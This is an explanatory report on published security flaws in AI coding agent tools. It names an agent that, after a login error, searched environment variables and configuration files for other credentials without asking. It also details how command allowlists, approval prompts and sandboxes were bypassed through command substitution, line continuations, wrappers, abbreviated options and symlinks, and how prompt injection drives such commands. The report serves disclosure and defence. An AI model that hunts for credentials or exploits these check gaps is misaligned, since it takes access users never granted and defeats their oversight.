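# Published vulnerabilities in AI agent tools: command check bypasses and API key leaks

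## What stands between an AI agent and the command line?

An AI agent tool is a program that lets a language model act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or calling online services. The best-known ones help programmers. They include Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic; Codex, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. OpenClaw, an open-source project that took its present name in January 2026, connects a model to messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack and to the user's own machine. All of these tools can run commands on a person's computer and have ways of checking a command before it runs. They also hold, or work close to, API keys, the secret strings that online services use to identify who is calling and who pays. Since 2025, researchers and vendors have published hundreds of security notices about such tools,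 many of them about failed checks or leaked keys.

### From the model's text to a running command

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop that starts when the user asks for something, such as a fix for failing tests. The model responds with a request to use an available tool, for example to read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request and sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. A single task can take dozens of these steps.

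When the request is a command, the harness hands it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands and starts other programs. The shell runs under the user's account, so the agent's command has the same rights as one the user typed. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That includes deleting files, installing software and sending data to any address the machine can reach.

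In ordinary software, the code fixes the behaviour, so an attacker who can't change the code has to find a bug in how it handles input. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) argues that in an agent, the model's output is itself a control signal. Whatever influences the model's text can influence what the computer does.

So the tool needs a command check, code that runs a proposed command, refuses it or asks the user first. Many tools add a sandbox, in which the operating system or a container limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. In *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. On a user's own machine, Codex runs in a sandbox by default, with no network access and write access only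 to the current project. In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on. Anthropic warns that without it, the boundary around the project folder is only an approval prompt, and an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can.

### The gate of three lists

Most command checks share a design that Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, call three-list gating. A denylist holds commands that the tool always refuses, such as destructive deletions. An allowlist holds commands that run without asking. Commands that match neither list go to a judge. Traditionally the judge is the user, who sees an approval prompt before the command runs. Some tools now use a second model as the judge.

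According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then "ask" rules, which prompt the user for approval, and then allow rules. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. A user who denies every command that begins with a program's name therefore can't allow one harmless use of it. Claude Code enforces these rules itself, so an instruction in the project's notes may change which commands the model tries, but not which ones Claude Code lets through.

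Other tools vary this scheme. Docker's *Permissions* describes much the same order, with deny rules checked before allow rules and the session's "safety mode" determining what happens to the rest. Codex applies the strictest matching rule (forbidden over prompt over allow, according to OpenAI's *Rules*), but these rules cover only commands that would run outside its sandbox. Cursor's recommended mode has no denylist step. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, allowlisted commands run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox where possible, and the rest go to a classifier, a model that judges whether a command is safe. OpenClaw lets the user choose between no prompts, prompts only when the allowlist doesn't match, and a prompt for every command. If a prompt is due and nobody can answer it, OpenClaw blocks the command by default, according to its *Exec approvals*.

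Suppose a programmer runs Claude Code in its manual mode and asks for a bug fix, and the model proposes `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's own tests. Claude Code first checks whether the line contains several commands, since each would need its own permission, and finds only one. It also strips a few known wrappers, such as a prefix that sets a time limit, so that the rules apply to the command inside. No deny or ask rule matches `npm test`, and no allow rule matches it yet. It also isn't one of the built-in read-only commands, such as listing a directory, that run without asking for permission.

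The programmer therefore sees a prompt with the description "Run the test suite", the command and up to four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to an automatic mode; no. The programmer picks the second. Claude Code saves an allow rule in a settings file inside the project, passes the command to the shell and returns the test results to the model. From then on, `npm test` runs in that project without a prompt.

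The saved rule matches text, however, and Anthropic cautions that a rule covers the command as the model usually writes it and is not a security boundary around the program. npm also looks up what "test" stands for in the project's own files, so the programmer has approved only a name, and npm will run whatever those files define under it.

### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

The gate's third branch, asking the user, works only if the user reads the prompts. Chen and Lin report that users approve 93% of requests to run a command. They conclude that the list of commands that require approval "largely regresses to an allowlist" and that protection therefore depends on the denylist. But they also found that 69.0–98.6% of the 1,709 real denylists they tested failed to block some of what they were meant to block.

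The 93% figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which says that "in practice users accept 93% of them anyway" but gives no sample or time period. "Them" means Claude Code's manual prompts in general, which cover file edits as well as commands, so Chen and Lin's version is narrower than the original. Anthropic also had good reason to mention the number, because it was introducing a feature meant to replace most of those prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure from August, 97%, also without a sample.

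A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most proposed commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve all of those. A better measure is the share of dangerous commands a reviewer stops. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that answers approval requests in OpenAI's Codex in the user's place. It approves around 99% of them, more than Claude Code's users do. Yet in OpenAI's tests it refused 90.3% of synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data.

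Anthropic has measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped the text of one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The result should be discounted somewhat, because the testers were working in a test environment where they had nothing to lose if a machine was ruined, and because Anthropic sells the alternative to human review. But 13.6% is so low that human review would probably still look like a poor safeguard after allowing for both. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this result. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes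 and only 3% of individual permission requests, so they do push back when the question looks like a real decision. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people at Cursor also stop reading repeated prompts carefully.

Many users also loosen the permission checks themselves. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter will run any program it receives. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

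Vendors have responded by having a model decide which actions to allow. Claude Code's auto mode, which does this, is now the default for interactive terminal sessions. Cursor has recommended its equivalent since 29 May 2026, and OpenAI's Codex offers one as an option. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the model's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so neither can mislead it. In Anthropic's early tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by staff and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer doesn't guarantee security either, because testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

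### Prompt injection

An attacker normally has no access to the machine, since someone who could already type commands there wouldn't need the agent. But an attacker can plant text in a file, web page or message that the agent will read. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows the planted text as if it were an instruction.

The attack works because an agent's normal work includes reading text that an attacker may have planted. To fix a bug, it may open source files that strangers wrote, error messages, bug reports and documentation. This all enters the model's context, the body of text it works from, alongside the user's request, and the model cannot reliably tell which words are the user's. If the model follows a planted instruction, it proposes the attacker's command, and the harness receives that command in the same form as any other. Chen and Lin therefore assume that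 the check cannot trust anything it receives. They also assume that the attacker knows the rules in advance, which is realistic, since projects often store their rule lists alongside their code.

Vendors state in many advisories that an attacker can exploit the flaw only by getting untrusted content into the model's context. That isn't hard to do when the tool mostly reads other people's code. The attacker must also get the model to follow the injected instructions, and models differ considerably in how often they do. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, against versions of Claude Code and Codex that were current in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review on, and 19.03% with full access. Trajectory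 Labs used its own browser connection without the safeguards in the vendors' browser products, so the results are a better measure of the models than of a complete installation.

An agent can also issue a dangerous command without any attacker involved. In one case from Anthropic's log of its own incidents, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials it could use.

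### Where the keys are

That agent knew where to look because keys are kept in a few predictable places. Many command-line programs read theirs from an environment variable, a named value that the shell passes to the programs it starts. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, Claude Code can read an API key this way. When people log in through a browser, it stores the resulting credentials in the Keychain, the encrypted store built into macOS, or, on Linux and Windows, in a file under the user's home directory. Developers often keep a project's own keys, such as those for databases or payment services, in a file named `.env`. One denylist that Chen and Lin found on GitHub had six rules, all meant to stop the agent from printing such files.

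Each request to the model's provider includes the API key in a header, one of the labelled lines at the start of a web request. A setting in Claude Code determines where these requests go, so anyone else who controls that setting may receive the key. Claude Code also saves each message and the result of each action to a plain-text file on the user's disk, including any key that a command prints. Anthropic says these files let users resume sessions later.

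On Linux, only the owner can read the credentials file, but the agent's commands run as the owner, so the file's permissions don't stop them from reading it. Environment variables offer no more protection, since programs the agent starts usually inherit them. OpenAI similarly warns that if Codex runs in a container with Codex's sandbox off, a malicious project can steal anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials.

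Hosted versions of agent tools can keep secrets where the agent can't reach them. Codex's cloud service removes configured secrets before the agent starts. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic holds the user's GitHub credential outside the virtual machine and adds it to outgoing traffic. On a laptop, the agent usually runs under the same user account that holds the keys.

### Identifiers and scores

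A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability, written as CVE-year-number. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign these identifiers. A GitHub advisory is a security notice on the code-hosting site GitHub. It has its own identifier, which begins with GHSA, and may also have a CVE. CVSS is a standard formula that scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. CWE is a standard catalogue of types of software weakness.

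Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, checked two Claude Code flaws against the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's list of CVEs. CVE-2025-59536, a code injection flaw (CWE-94), has a CVSS score of 8.8. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project. CVE-2026-21852, with a score of 7.5, allowed a malicious project to extract data, including Anthropic API keys, before the user had confirmed that they trusted it. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

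The published flaws that matter when judging an agent's safeguards are those that let something past a check or exposed a credential. A foolish command from the model doesn't count if the check stops it, and neither does a harmful command that the user reads in full and approves.

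## How can a command pass the check and still do something forbidden?

A command check examines the text of a command. If the text passes, the agent tool sends it to the shell, which interprets it by its own rules, and each program the shell starts then does the same with its part of the command. If the shell or a program interprets the text differently from the check, a command that passed can still do something forbidden.

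In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) examined eight current coding agents and found that all of them analyse a command with a parser, code that breaks a line into its parts, and then pass the original string to a system shell. Li also counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass approval of shell commands. Ten coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and GitHub's Copilot, account for 58, and OpenClaw alone for 113. The total includes approval bypasses with any cause, so the number caused by misread commands must be lower.

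### Two readings of one line

Suppose an agent tool has a single entry on its allowlist: `echo`, a command that prints whatever text follows it. Everything else needs the user's approval. The model proposes this line:

`echo "Today is $(date)"`

A simple check looks only at the first word, `echo`, and allows the line. But when a dollar sign followed by a command in parentheses appears inside double quotes, the shell runs that command and replaces the expression with its output. This is called command substitution. Here the shell runs `date` first, then runs `echo` with the finished sentence, although the allowlist covered only `echo`. This is harmless because `date` only prints the current date and time, but the check would have allowed any command in the parentheses.

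A check that refuses every line containing a dollar sign followed by an opening parenthesis would also stop harmless lines. The shell leaves everything inside single quotes alone, so `echo '$(date)'` just prints the characters `$(date)`. The check therefore has to handle quotes, backquotes (an older way of writing a command substitution), and the backslash, which can switch off the special meaning of the character after it. Each such rule makes the check reproduce more of the shell's own parsing, and any rule that is missing or slightly wrong leaves a gap. But refusing every unclear line sends more lines to the approval prompt, where users say yes to almost everything.

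A check that parses a command exactly as the shell does can still miss a forbidden action, because the program interprets its own options after the shell has split the line into words. For example, `date` normally prints the time, but one of its options sets the computer's clock if the user has permission. The shell's grammar doesn't distinguish that option from one that only changes the output format, so the check also needs rules specific to `date`.

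Li uses "parse divergence" for a disagreement about how a line divides into commands and words, and "utility divergence" for a disagreement about what a program does with its arguments. Li compared each tool's decisions with what the Bash shell did and found mismatches in all eight tools. The new mismatches, which Li reported to the vendors on 22 November 2026, were unpatched when the paper appeared.

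These gaps matter because an attacker who uses prompt injection can pick a command's exact wording, and will pick one that the check and the shell interpret differently. A programmer has little reason to write a command that way.

### Three OpenClaw flaws, fixed within three days

OpenClaw's source code is public, so its patches show what the old code did. Suwansathit and colleagues analysed three flaws in OpenClaw's allowlist that the developers patched between 22 and 24 February 2026. The flaws were reported and fixed separately.

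One vulnerability involved line continuation. A programmer can spread a long command over several lines by ending each line except the last with a backslash. The shell deletes each backslash and the line break after it and joins the pieces, even in the middle of a word, so `da`, a backslash, a line break and `te` become `date`. It does the same inside double quotes.

OpenClaw's check kept a list of the characters that a backslash turns into ordinary text inside double quotes. The list correctly included the dollar sign, the double quote and the backslash, but it wrongly included the line break. The shell removes an escaped line break, which joins the characters on either side of it. A command substitution begins with a dollar sign followed by a parenthesis, so an escaped line break between the two hid the substitution from the check.

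GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-28460* (2026) describes a line that passed OpenClaw's check as an allowlisted `echo`, while the shell also ran commands that weren't on the allowlist. The developers fixed this in version 2026.2.22 by removing the line break from the list of escaped characters and adding a function that searches for line continuations before the analysis begins. If the function finds one, the analysis counts as failed and the allowlist can't approve the line. The second change is safer because it doesn't depend on interpreting the continuation correctly, though it also blocks legitimate commands that contain one.

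Another of the three flaws involved programs that contain many other programs. BusyBox and Toybox each pack small versions of dozens of standard Unix tools, including a shell, into a single file, which makes them popular on small Linux systems. The word after the program's name selects the tool, so `busybox date` runs BusyBox's version of `date`.

When a user answers an OpenClaw approval prompt with "always allow", OpenClaw saves the path of the approved program to its allowlist. If the program is on OpenClaw's list of known wrappers, such as `nice`, which starts another program with a lower priority, OpenClaw saves the path of the program inside instead. The list of wrappers didn't include BusyBox or Toybox, so OpenClaw saved their own paths. If a user chose "always allow" for one harmless command run through BusyBox's shell, any later command run through that shell matched the saved entry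 and ran without a prompt.

According to GCVE's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G* (2026), an entry in another public vulnerability database, version 2026.2.23 ties the approval to the inner program and fails closed, saving no permission when it can't be sure what that program is. The developers wrote a new function that sorts a command into one of three results: no wrapper, a wrapper whose contents OpenClaw can identify, or blocked, in which case OpenClaw saves nothing. Suwansathit and colleagues see the need for new code as the clearest sign that the original design assumed a fixed set of wrappers and had no way to deal with others.

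The BusyBox flaw is CVE-2026-22175. OpenClaw fixed a broader flaw, CVE-2026-29607, slightly earlier, in version 2026.2.22. In the broader flaw, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-29607* (2026), "always allow" saved the wrapper instead of examining the command inside it. An attacker could get a harmless wrapped command approved and then run a different one.

OpenClaw dealt with wrappers in one version and had to deal with BusyBox and Toybox in the next. OSV's *CVE-2026-43530* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes another weakness in how approvals covered tools run through BusyBox and Toybox, which let an attacker obscure which tool would run. The affected versions start with 2026.2.23, the release that contained the February fix, and end before 2026.4.12. This suggests that the fix solved only part of the problem or created a new version of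 it.

The third patch dealt with abbreviated option names. OpenClaw lets the user list "safe bins", programs that may run without approval as long as they avoid certain options. For `sort`, which puts lines of text in order, one forbidden option names a program to compress temporary files, and `sort` would run whatever program was named.

OpenClaw looked for forbidden options by matching their full names exactly. The GNU versions of these tools, which are standard on most Linux systems, also accept a shortened name if it fits only one option, so `sort --rev` does the same as `sort --reverse`. A shortened form of the forbidden option didn't match the entry on the list. OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026) adds that the code also wrongly accepted long options it didn't recognise if they came with a value. The shortened form therefore passed the check, and `sort` treated it as the full option.

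Version 2026.2.23 expands abbreviated options to their full names by the GNU rules before comparing them with the list. It also rejects unknown or ambiguous options, which probably matters more than the expansion because it covers spellings the developers haven't thought of. NVD's *CVE-2026-32059* and GitLab's *CVE-2026-28363* (2026) describe the same flaw.

The attack worked only against users who ran OpenClaw in allowlist mode, were prompted only for commands that didn't match, and had `sort` on their list of safe programs, where OpenClaw doesn't put it by default. Two other advisories also involve `sort`. GitLab's *GHSA-vmqr-rc7x-3446* (2026) covers the full name of the compression option, which OpenClaw must have blocked before the abbreviation became a way around the block. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32017* (2026) covers a one-letter option joined to its value as a single word, which passed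 the check and let `sort` write to a file.

### Words, programs and options

Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three February flaws to a gap between a "lexical model", which looks at the characters of a command, and the "semantic reality" of what the command does. A line continuation changes where words begin and end, a program like BusyBox changes which program runs, and an abbreviation changes which options are in force. The argument fits the patches well. However, the three flaws are a hand-picked sample from 77 advisories about OpenClaw's command rules, so they don't show how common this cause is.

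A check can also read more of a command than the shell runs, as in an OpenClaw flaw from March 2026. In a shell command, an unquoted hash sign starts a comment, and the shell ignores the rest of the line. If a user approves `date # then list the files`, only `date` runs. But GitLab reports that when the user chose "always allow", OpenClaw could save the part after the hash sign as a trusted command, a permission nobody had meant to give. Version 2026.3.7 makes the check stop where the shell stops.

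OpenClaw has continued to have flaws of this kind. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53866* (2026), published in June, concerns inline commands, which a shell receives as an argument instead of from a prompt or a file. OpenClaw's parser handled some forms of these commands in a branch of the code that never received the allowlist's decision. The BusyBox flaw, four months earlier, also involved inline commands.

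### Claude Code's read-only commands

Claude Code lets read-only commands run without asking for permission, which is safe only if the check correctly identifies commands that, with all their options, only read data. In December 2025 Anthropic disclosed that this check had failed. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) attributes the failure to errors in parsing shell commands "related to $IFS and short CLI flags". A crafted command could pass as read-only and run arbitrary code. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.93.

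IFS is a shell variable that holds the characters the shell uses to split expanded text into words, normally the space, the tab and the line break. Because the shell replaces the variable with these characters when it expands the line, a string with no visible spaces can become several words before a program receives it. A check that splits the line at visible spaces still counts that string as one word.

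The one-letter options of command-line programs, called short flags, raise a similar problem. Users can usually combine them, so `ls -la` means `ls -l -a`. Many programs also let a value directly follow the letter, as in `head -n5`, which prints the first five lines of a file. A check can't tell whether `-abc` is three options or one option and its value unless it knows which letters take a value in each program it approves.

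Anthropic's notice doesn't include the commands that got through, so it doesn't show exactly how the two features were involved. RyotaK of the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, who reported the flaw, found eight variants, and Anthropic replaced the denylist behind the check with an allowlist.

Switching from a list of dangerous forms to a list of safe ones makes sense, because a form missing from the list then only causes an extra prompt for the user instead of getting through. But an allowlist check still has to break the command into parts before it can compare them, and a mistake in that step can make a dangerous command look safe.

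On 3 February 2026 Anthropic disclosed a flaw in how Claude Code handled `find`, a program that searches folders for files. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026), an error in command parsing let untrusted commands run through `find` without the confirmation prompt in every version before 2.0.72. `find` is difficult to approve by name because it can also delete the files it finds or run another program on each of them. Whether the error involved these features isn't public. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) gives the same description and credits a researcher who reported the flaw through HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform.

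Version 2.0.72 came well after 1.0.93, so releases with the redesigned check were vulnerable too. It is unclear from the notice whether the `find` error predated the redesign or came in with later code. Either way, the new allowlist didn't end parsing errors in Claude Code.

Earlier notices concern other commands. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025), from August, concerns `echo`, the command from the invented example, and credits Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025), from September, concerns `rg`, the command name of the search program ripgrep. NVIDIA's AI red team, which tests the company's own and other systems by attacking them, reported that vulnerability. Both notices give the cause only as "an error in command parsing", in nearly the same words as the notice about `find`. They don't show whether Anthropic has fixed a general weakness or one instance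 of it.

Some of Claude Code's other bypasses had different causes. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) describes a default list of safe commands that was too broad, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25722* (2026) describes write protection that failed after a change of folder. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* covers a related flaw in file-writing limits.

It is hard to say how much harm all this caused. The CVE record for the read-only flaw, MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. On the day of publication, CISA marked exploitation as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a demonstration of the attack existed but CISA had no evidence of its use against victims.

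### Cursor, Codex and Copilot

Cursor's allowlist failed on almost the same command as the invented example with `echo` and `date`. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54131*, an attacker could bypass the allowlist in versions before 1.3 with a command substitution, written with either `$(...)` or backquotes. The flaw affected users who had switched from Cursor's default at the time, approving every command, to letting it run allowlisted commands automatically.

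The next bypass used brace expansion, a shell shorthand that turns a list in curly brackets into separate words. For example, `echo {red,blue}` prints "red blue". The list contains no spaces, so a parser that doesn't support the shorthand may treat it as a single word. *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, reports that a command substitution with its contents in this form passed Cursor's allowlist and ran without confirmation. The flaw affected versions from 1.3.4 up to 2.0. All of these came after the release that fixed the earlier flaw, but the check still handled command substitutions only when they were written in the usual way.

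A third Cursor flaw involved shell built-ins, which are commands the shell runs itself instead of starting a separate program. One built-in, `export`, sets environment variables. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708*, Cursor versions before 2.3 ran certain built-ins without approval even if they were not on the allowlist. An attacker could use them to change environment variables that influence trusted commands.

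An attacker can exploit such a flaw without changing the text of the trusted command. For example, the variable `TZ` sets the time zone, so `date` prints a different time depending on its value. Other variables determine which helper programs a command starts. A check that judges each line separately can approve the same command both in a clean shell and in one where an attacker has changed these variables. CISA had recorded no exploitation of this flaw by 14 January 2026.

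OpenAI's Codex had a simple case of utility divergence. Its command-line version automatically approved ripgrep, a search program, but some of ripgrep's options make it start other programs, such as a converter that prepares each file for the search. NVD's *CVE-2025-54558* lists the options that Codex let through before version 0.9.0. Even if the check had split the command into words correctly, it could have missed the danger, because it approved ripgrep without regard to what some of its options do.

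GitHub's Copilot CLI, the command-line version of its coding agent, let read-only commands run freely and required approval for commands that might write. In March 2026 GitHub disclosed that a command could contain hidden instructions and still count as read-only. NVD's *CVE-2026-29783* explains the mechanism. Bash, the most common Linux shell, can do more with a variable than insert its value. It can assign a new value, use the value as the name of another variable, or treat the value as the text of a prompt and run any command substitution (an embedded command) in that text. It can also run a command substitution nested inside any of these forms.

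All of this can happen in the arguments of a harmless program. The check treated the command as a read-only program followed by odd-looking text, but Bash processed that text first, so the damage was done before the program started. The flaw also affected people who still required approval for commands that write, because the check didn't recognize these commands as writes. GitHub fixed the flaw in version 0.0.423.

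Google's Gemini CLI has a mode named "yolo" that approves actions automatically, and users could combine it with a list of permitted tools. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* explains that earlier versions ignored the list's detailed entries in yolo mode, so a user who had permitted only `echo` had permitted every command. The effect is the same as in the Cursor and Copilot cases, but Gemini CLI never applied the rule, so better parsing would not have helped.

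### Four recurring mistakes

Most misreadings belong to one of four classes, although some flaws fit two. For example, OpenClaw's line-continuation flaw let an unusual spelling hide one command inside another. The notices about `echo`, `rg` and `find` in Claude Code contain too little detail to classify those flaws with confidence.

| Class | What the check misses | Published flaws |
|---|---|---|
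| An overlooked option | A normally harmless program has an option that makes it write a file or start another program | Codex: CVE-2025-54558; OpenClaw: GHSA-vmqr-rc7x-3446 |
| An alternative spelling | The shell or the program accepts a form that the check doesn't recognise | OpenClaw: CVE-2026-32059, also numbered CVE-2026-28363; Cursor: the brace expansion flaw that HiddenLayer reported |
| A command within a command | An approved line or program carries a second command inside it | Cursor: CVE-2025-54131; Copilot CLI: CVE-2026-29783; OpenClaw: CVE-2026-28460 and CVE-2026-22175 |
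| Disagreement over where an argument ends | The check divides the line into different words or options from those that the shell or program uses | Claude Code: CVE-2025-66032; OpenClaw: CVE-2026-32017 |

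## How can an approval cover something the user never agreed to?

Even if the command check parses a command exactly as the shell does, an approval gives the user little protection when the prompt describes one action and the harness carries out another.

An approval is sound only if the prompt shows what will really happen. The action must also stay the same until it runs, which may be weeks after the user answers if they chose "don't ask again". And the agent must not be able to edit the record of approvals or the settings that determine when the tool asks. Published flaws have broken all of these conditions, often in ways that a careful user could not have noticed.

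### A prompt that names the wrong file

A symbolic link is a small file that holds only the path of another file or folder. When a program writes to the link, the operating system changes the file at that path. Programmers use links to make one file appear in several places. Git, which most projects use to store their code and its past versions, also stores links, so anyone who downloads a project gets its links too.

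*GhostApproval*, a report published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes how six coding assistants handled a link in a hostile project. The link had the name of an ordinary settings file but pointed to a sensitive file outside the project, such as one that controls who may log in to the machine. The project's notes asked for a change to the "settings file" during set-up. When the user told the agent to follow the notes, the model proposed the edit, the harness wrote to the link, and the operating system changed the sensitive file.

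Security researchers have known about symlink following (CWE-61) for decades. The assistants differed in what they showed the user and when.

| Product | What the user saw | When the outside file changed | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button | Before the button appeared | Fixed (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Augment | No prompt | At once | No fix yet |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | After the user agreed | Anthropic rejected the report; versions from 2.1.173 on show a warning |
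| Cursor | The proposed change, under the link's name | After the user clicked "Accept" | Fixed in 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's name | After the user agreed | Fixed, no CVE yet |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons | Before the buttons appeared | No fix yet |

Wiz found the clearest mismatch between prompt and action in Claude Code. In one test, the model's reasoning identified the file as a link to Claude Code's settings, but the approval prompt showed only "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Besides the link itself, Wiz counts the prompt as a second weakness, a user interface that misrepresents critical information (CWE-451). The harness could have found the real target without the model's help, because any program can ask the operating system where a link leads.

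Anthropic closed the report as outside its threat model, saying the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. It later told Wiz that Claude Code's edit prompts had included a warning about links since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz sent its report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Either the warning didn't appear in Wiz's scenario or one side has the version wrong.

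Cursor's flaw looks worse in its CVE record than in Wiz's account. According to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), versions of Cursor before 3.0 worked out a file's real location before each write to confirm that it was inside the project. If that step failed, Cursor used the original path, which appeared to be inside the project, and wrote to it without asking. An attacker could make the step fail on purpose, for example by pointing the symlink at a file that didn't exist yet.

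The user in Wiz's test clicked "Accept" on a prompt that showed a misleading name, while the CVE record describes a write with no approval. The two accounts may describe two routes through the same weak code. The record's example explains its severity score of 9.3 out of 10. An attacker could overwrite the helper program that Cursor uses for its sandbox, and later commands would then run outside the sandbox. The developers had treated a path as safe when the code could not resolve it.

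Amazon Q Developer is a set of code editor plugins that share a component called Language Servers for AWS. Before version 1.69.0, this component didn't check where a link led. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists the first fixed plugin versions as 2.20 for Visual Studio Code, 4.3 for JetBrains editors, 2.7.4 for Eclipse and 1.94.0.0 for the Visual Studio toolkit. There is no workaround for people who can't update. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12958 (GCVE-0-2026-12958)* (2026) includes CISA's assessment, which records no exploitation, and CISA recorded the same for the Cursor flaw. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* also found no evidence of real attacks.

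Windsurf and Amazon Q both changed the file first and offered to undo the change afterwards. That may work nearly as well as asking first for an ordinary edit to source code, but not for a file that controls access to the machine. An attacker can use the new access before the user has read the prompt, and clicking "Reject" then restores the file without removing the intruder. Augment, which didn't ask the user at all, also followed links when it read files. In Wiz's test, it displayed fake cloud credentials from outside the project in its chat.

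Wiz recommends that tools resolve links before they show a prompt, warn clearly when the real file is outside the project, and never write before the user has answered. A tool that does all this can still write to a file the user didn't approve if it resolves the link once for the prompt and again for the write, because someone may have changed the link in between.

### Approved once, changed later

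Security researchers call that kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, or a check-to-use gap. A program checks one thing, or a user approves it, and the program then uses something else. In older software the gap often lasts a fraction of a second, and the attacker has to make the change within that time. Agent tools can leave the gap open for months, because they save approvals and reuse them.

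Cursor had a gap of this sort in how it handled MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. Many of these servers run on the user's own computer, and the agent tool starts them with a command from a settings file. In Cursor, that file can be a project configuration file, which is stored with the project's code and shared by everyone who works on the project. Cursor asked each user to approve a server when it first appeared.

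Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, report in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name, not to the command the server ran. In their demonstration, an attacker added a server with a harmless command to a shared project and waited for a colleague to approve it. The attacker then replaced the command but kept the name. From then on, Cursor ran the new command without a prompt whenever the colleague synchronised or reopened the project.

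The flaw affected Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) scores it at 7.2 and says the attacker needs high privileges. The attacker needs permission to change a project branch that the victim is using, or another way to write files on the victim's machine. That limits the attack mostly to insiders and people who have taken over a team member's account.

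Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. In Check Point's tests of the new version, any change to a server's entry triggered a new prompt, even a single added space. This strictness is probably right, because a tool that tried to tell important changes from trivial ones would have to interpret the command, which is difficult. However, the check covers only the text of the entry. If the command starts a script, somebody can presumably change the script without triggering a new prompt. A saved approval of `npm test` has the same weakness.

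A command such as `npm test` does different things in different folders, so a user who approves it is approving it for a particular folder. For one type of execution, labeled `host=node`, OpenClaw included the folder's path in the approval. According to GCVE's *GHSA-F7WW-2725-QVW2* (2026), OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.25 could still run the approved command in a different folder.

OpenClaw checked where an approved command would run by comparing the visible text of the path, which can stay the same when the folder it leads to changes. Suppose a user approves `npm test` in `/work/current/app`, and `current` is a symbolic link to this month's copy of the project. If an attacker then points `current` at another folder, the path is still `/work/current/app`, but npm finds a different project there and runs that project's tests.

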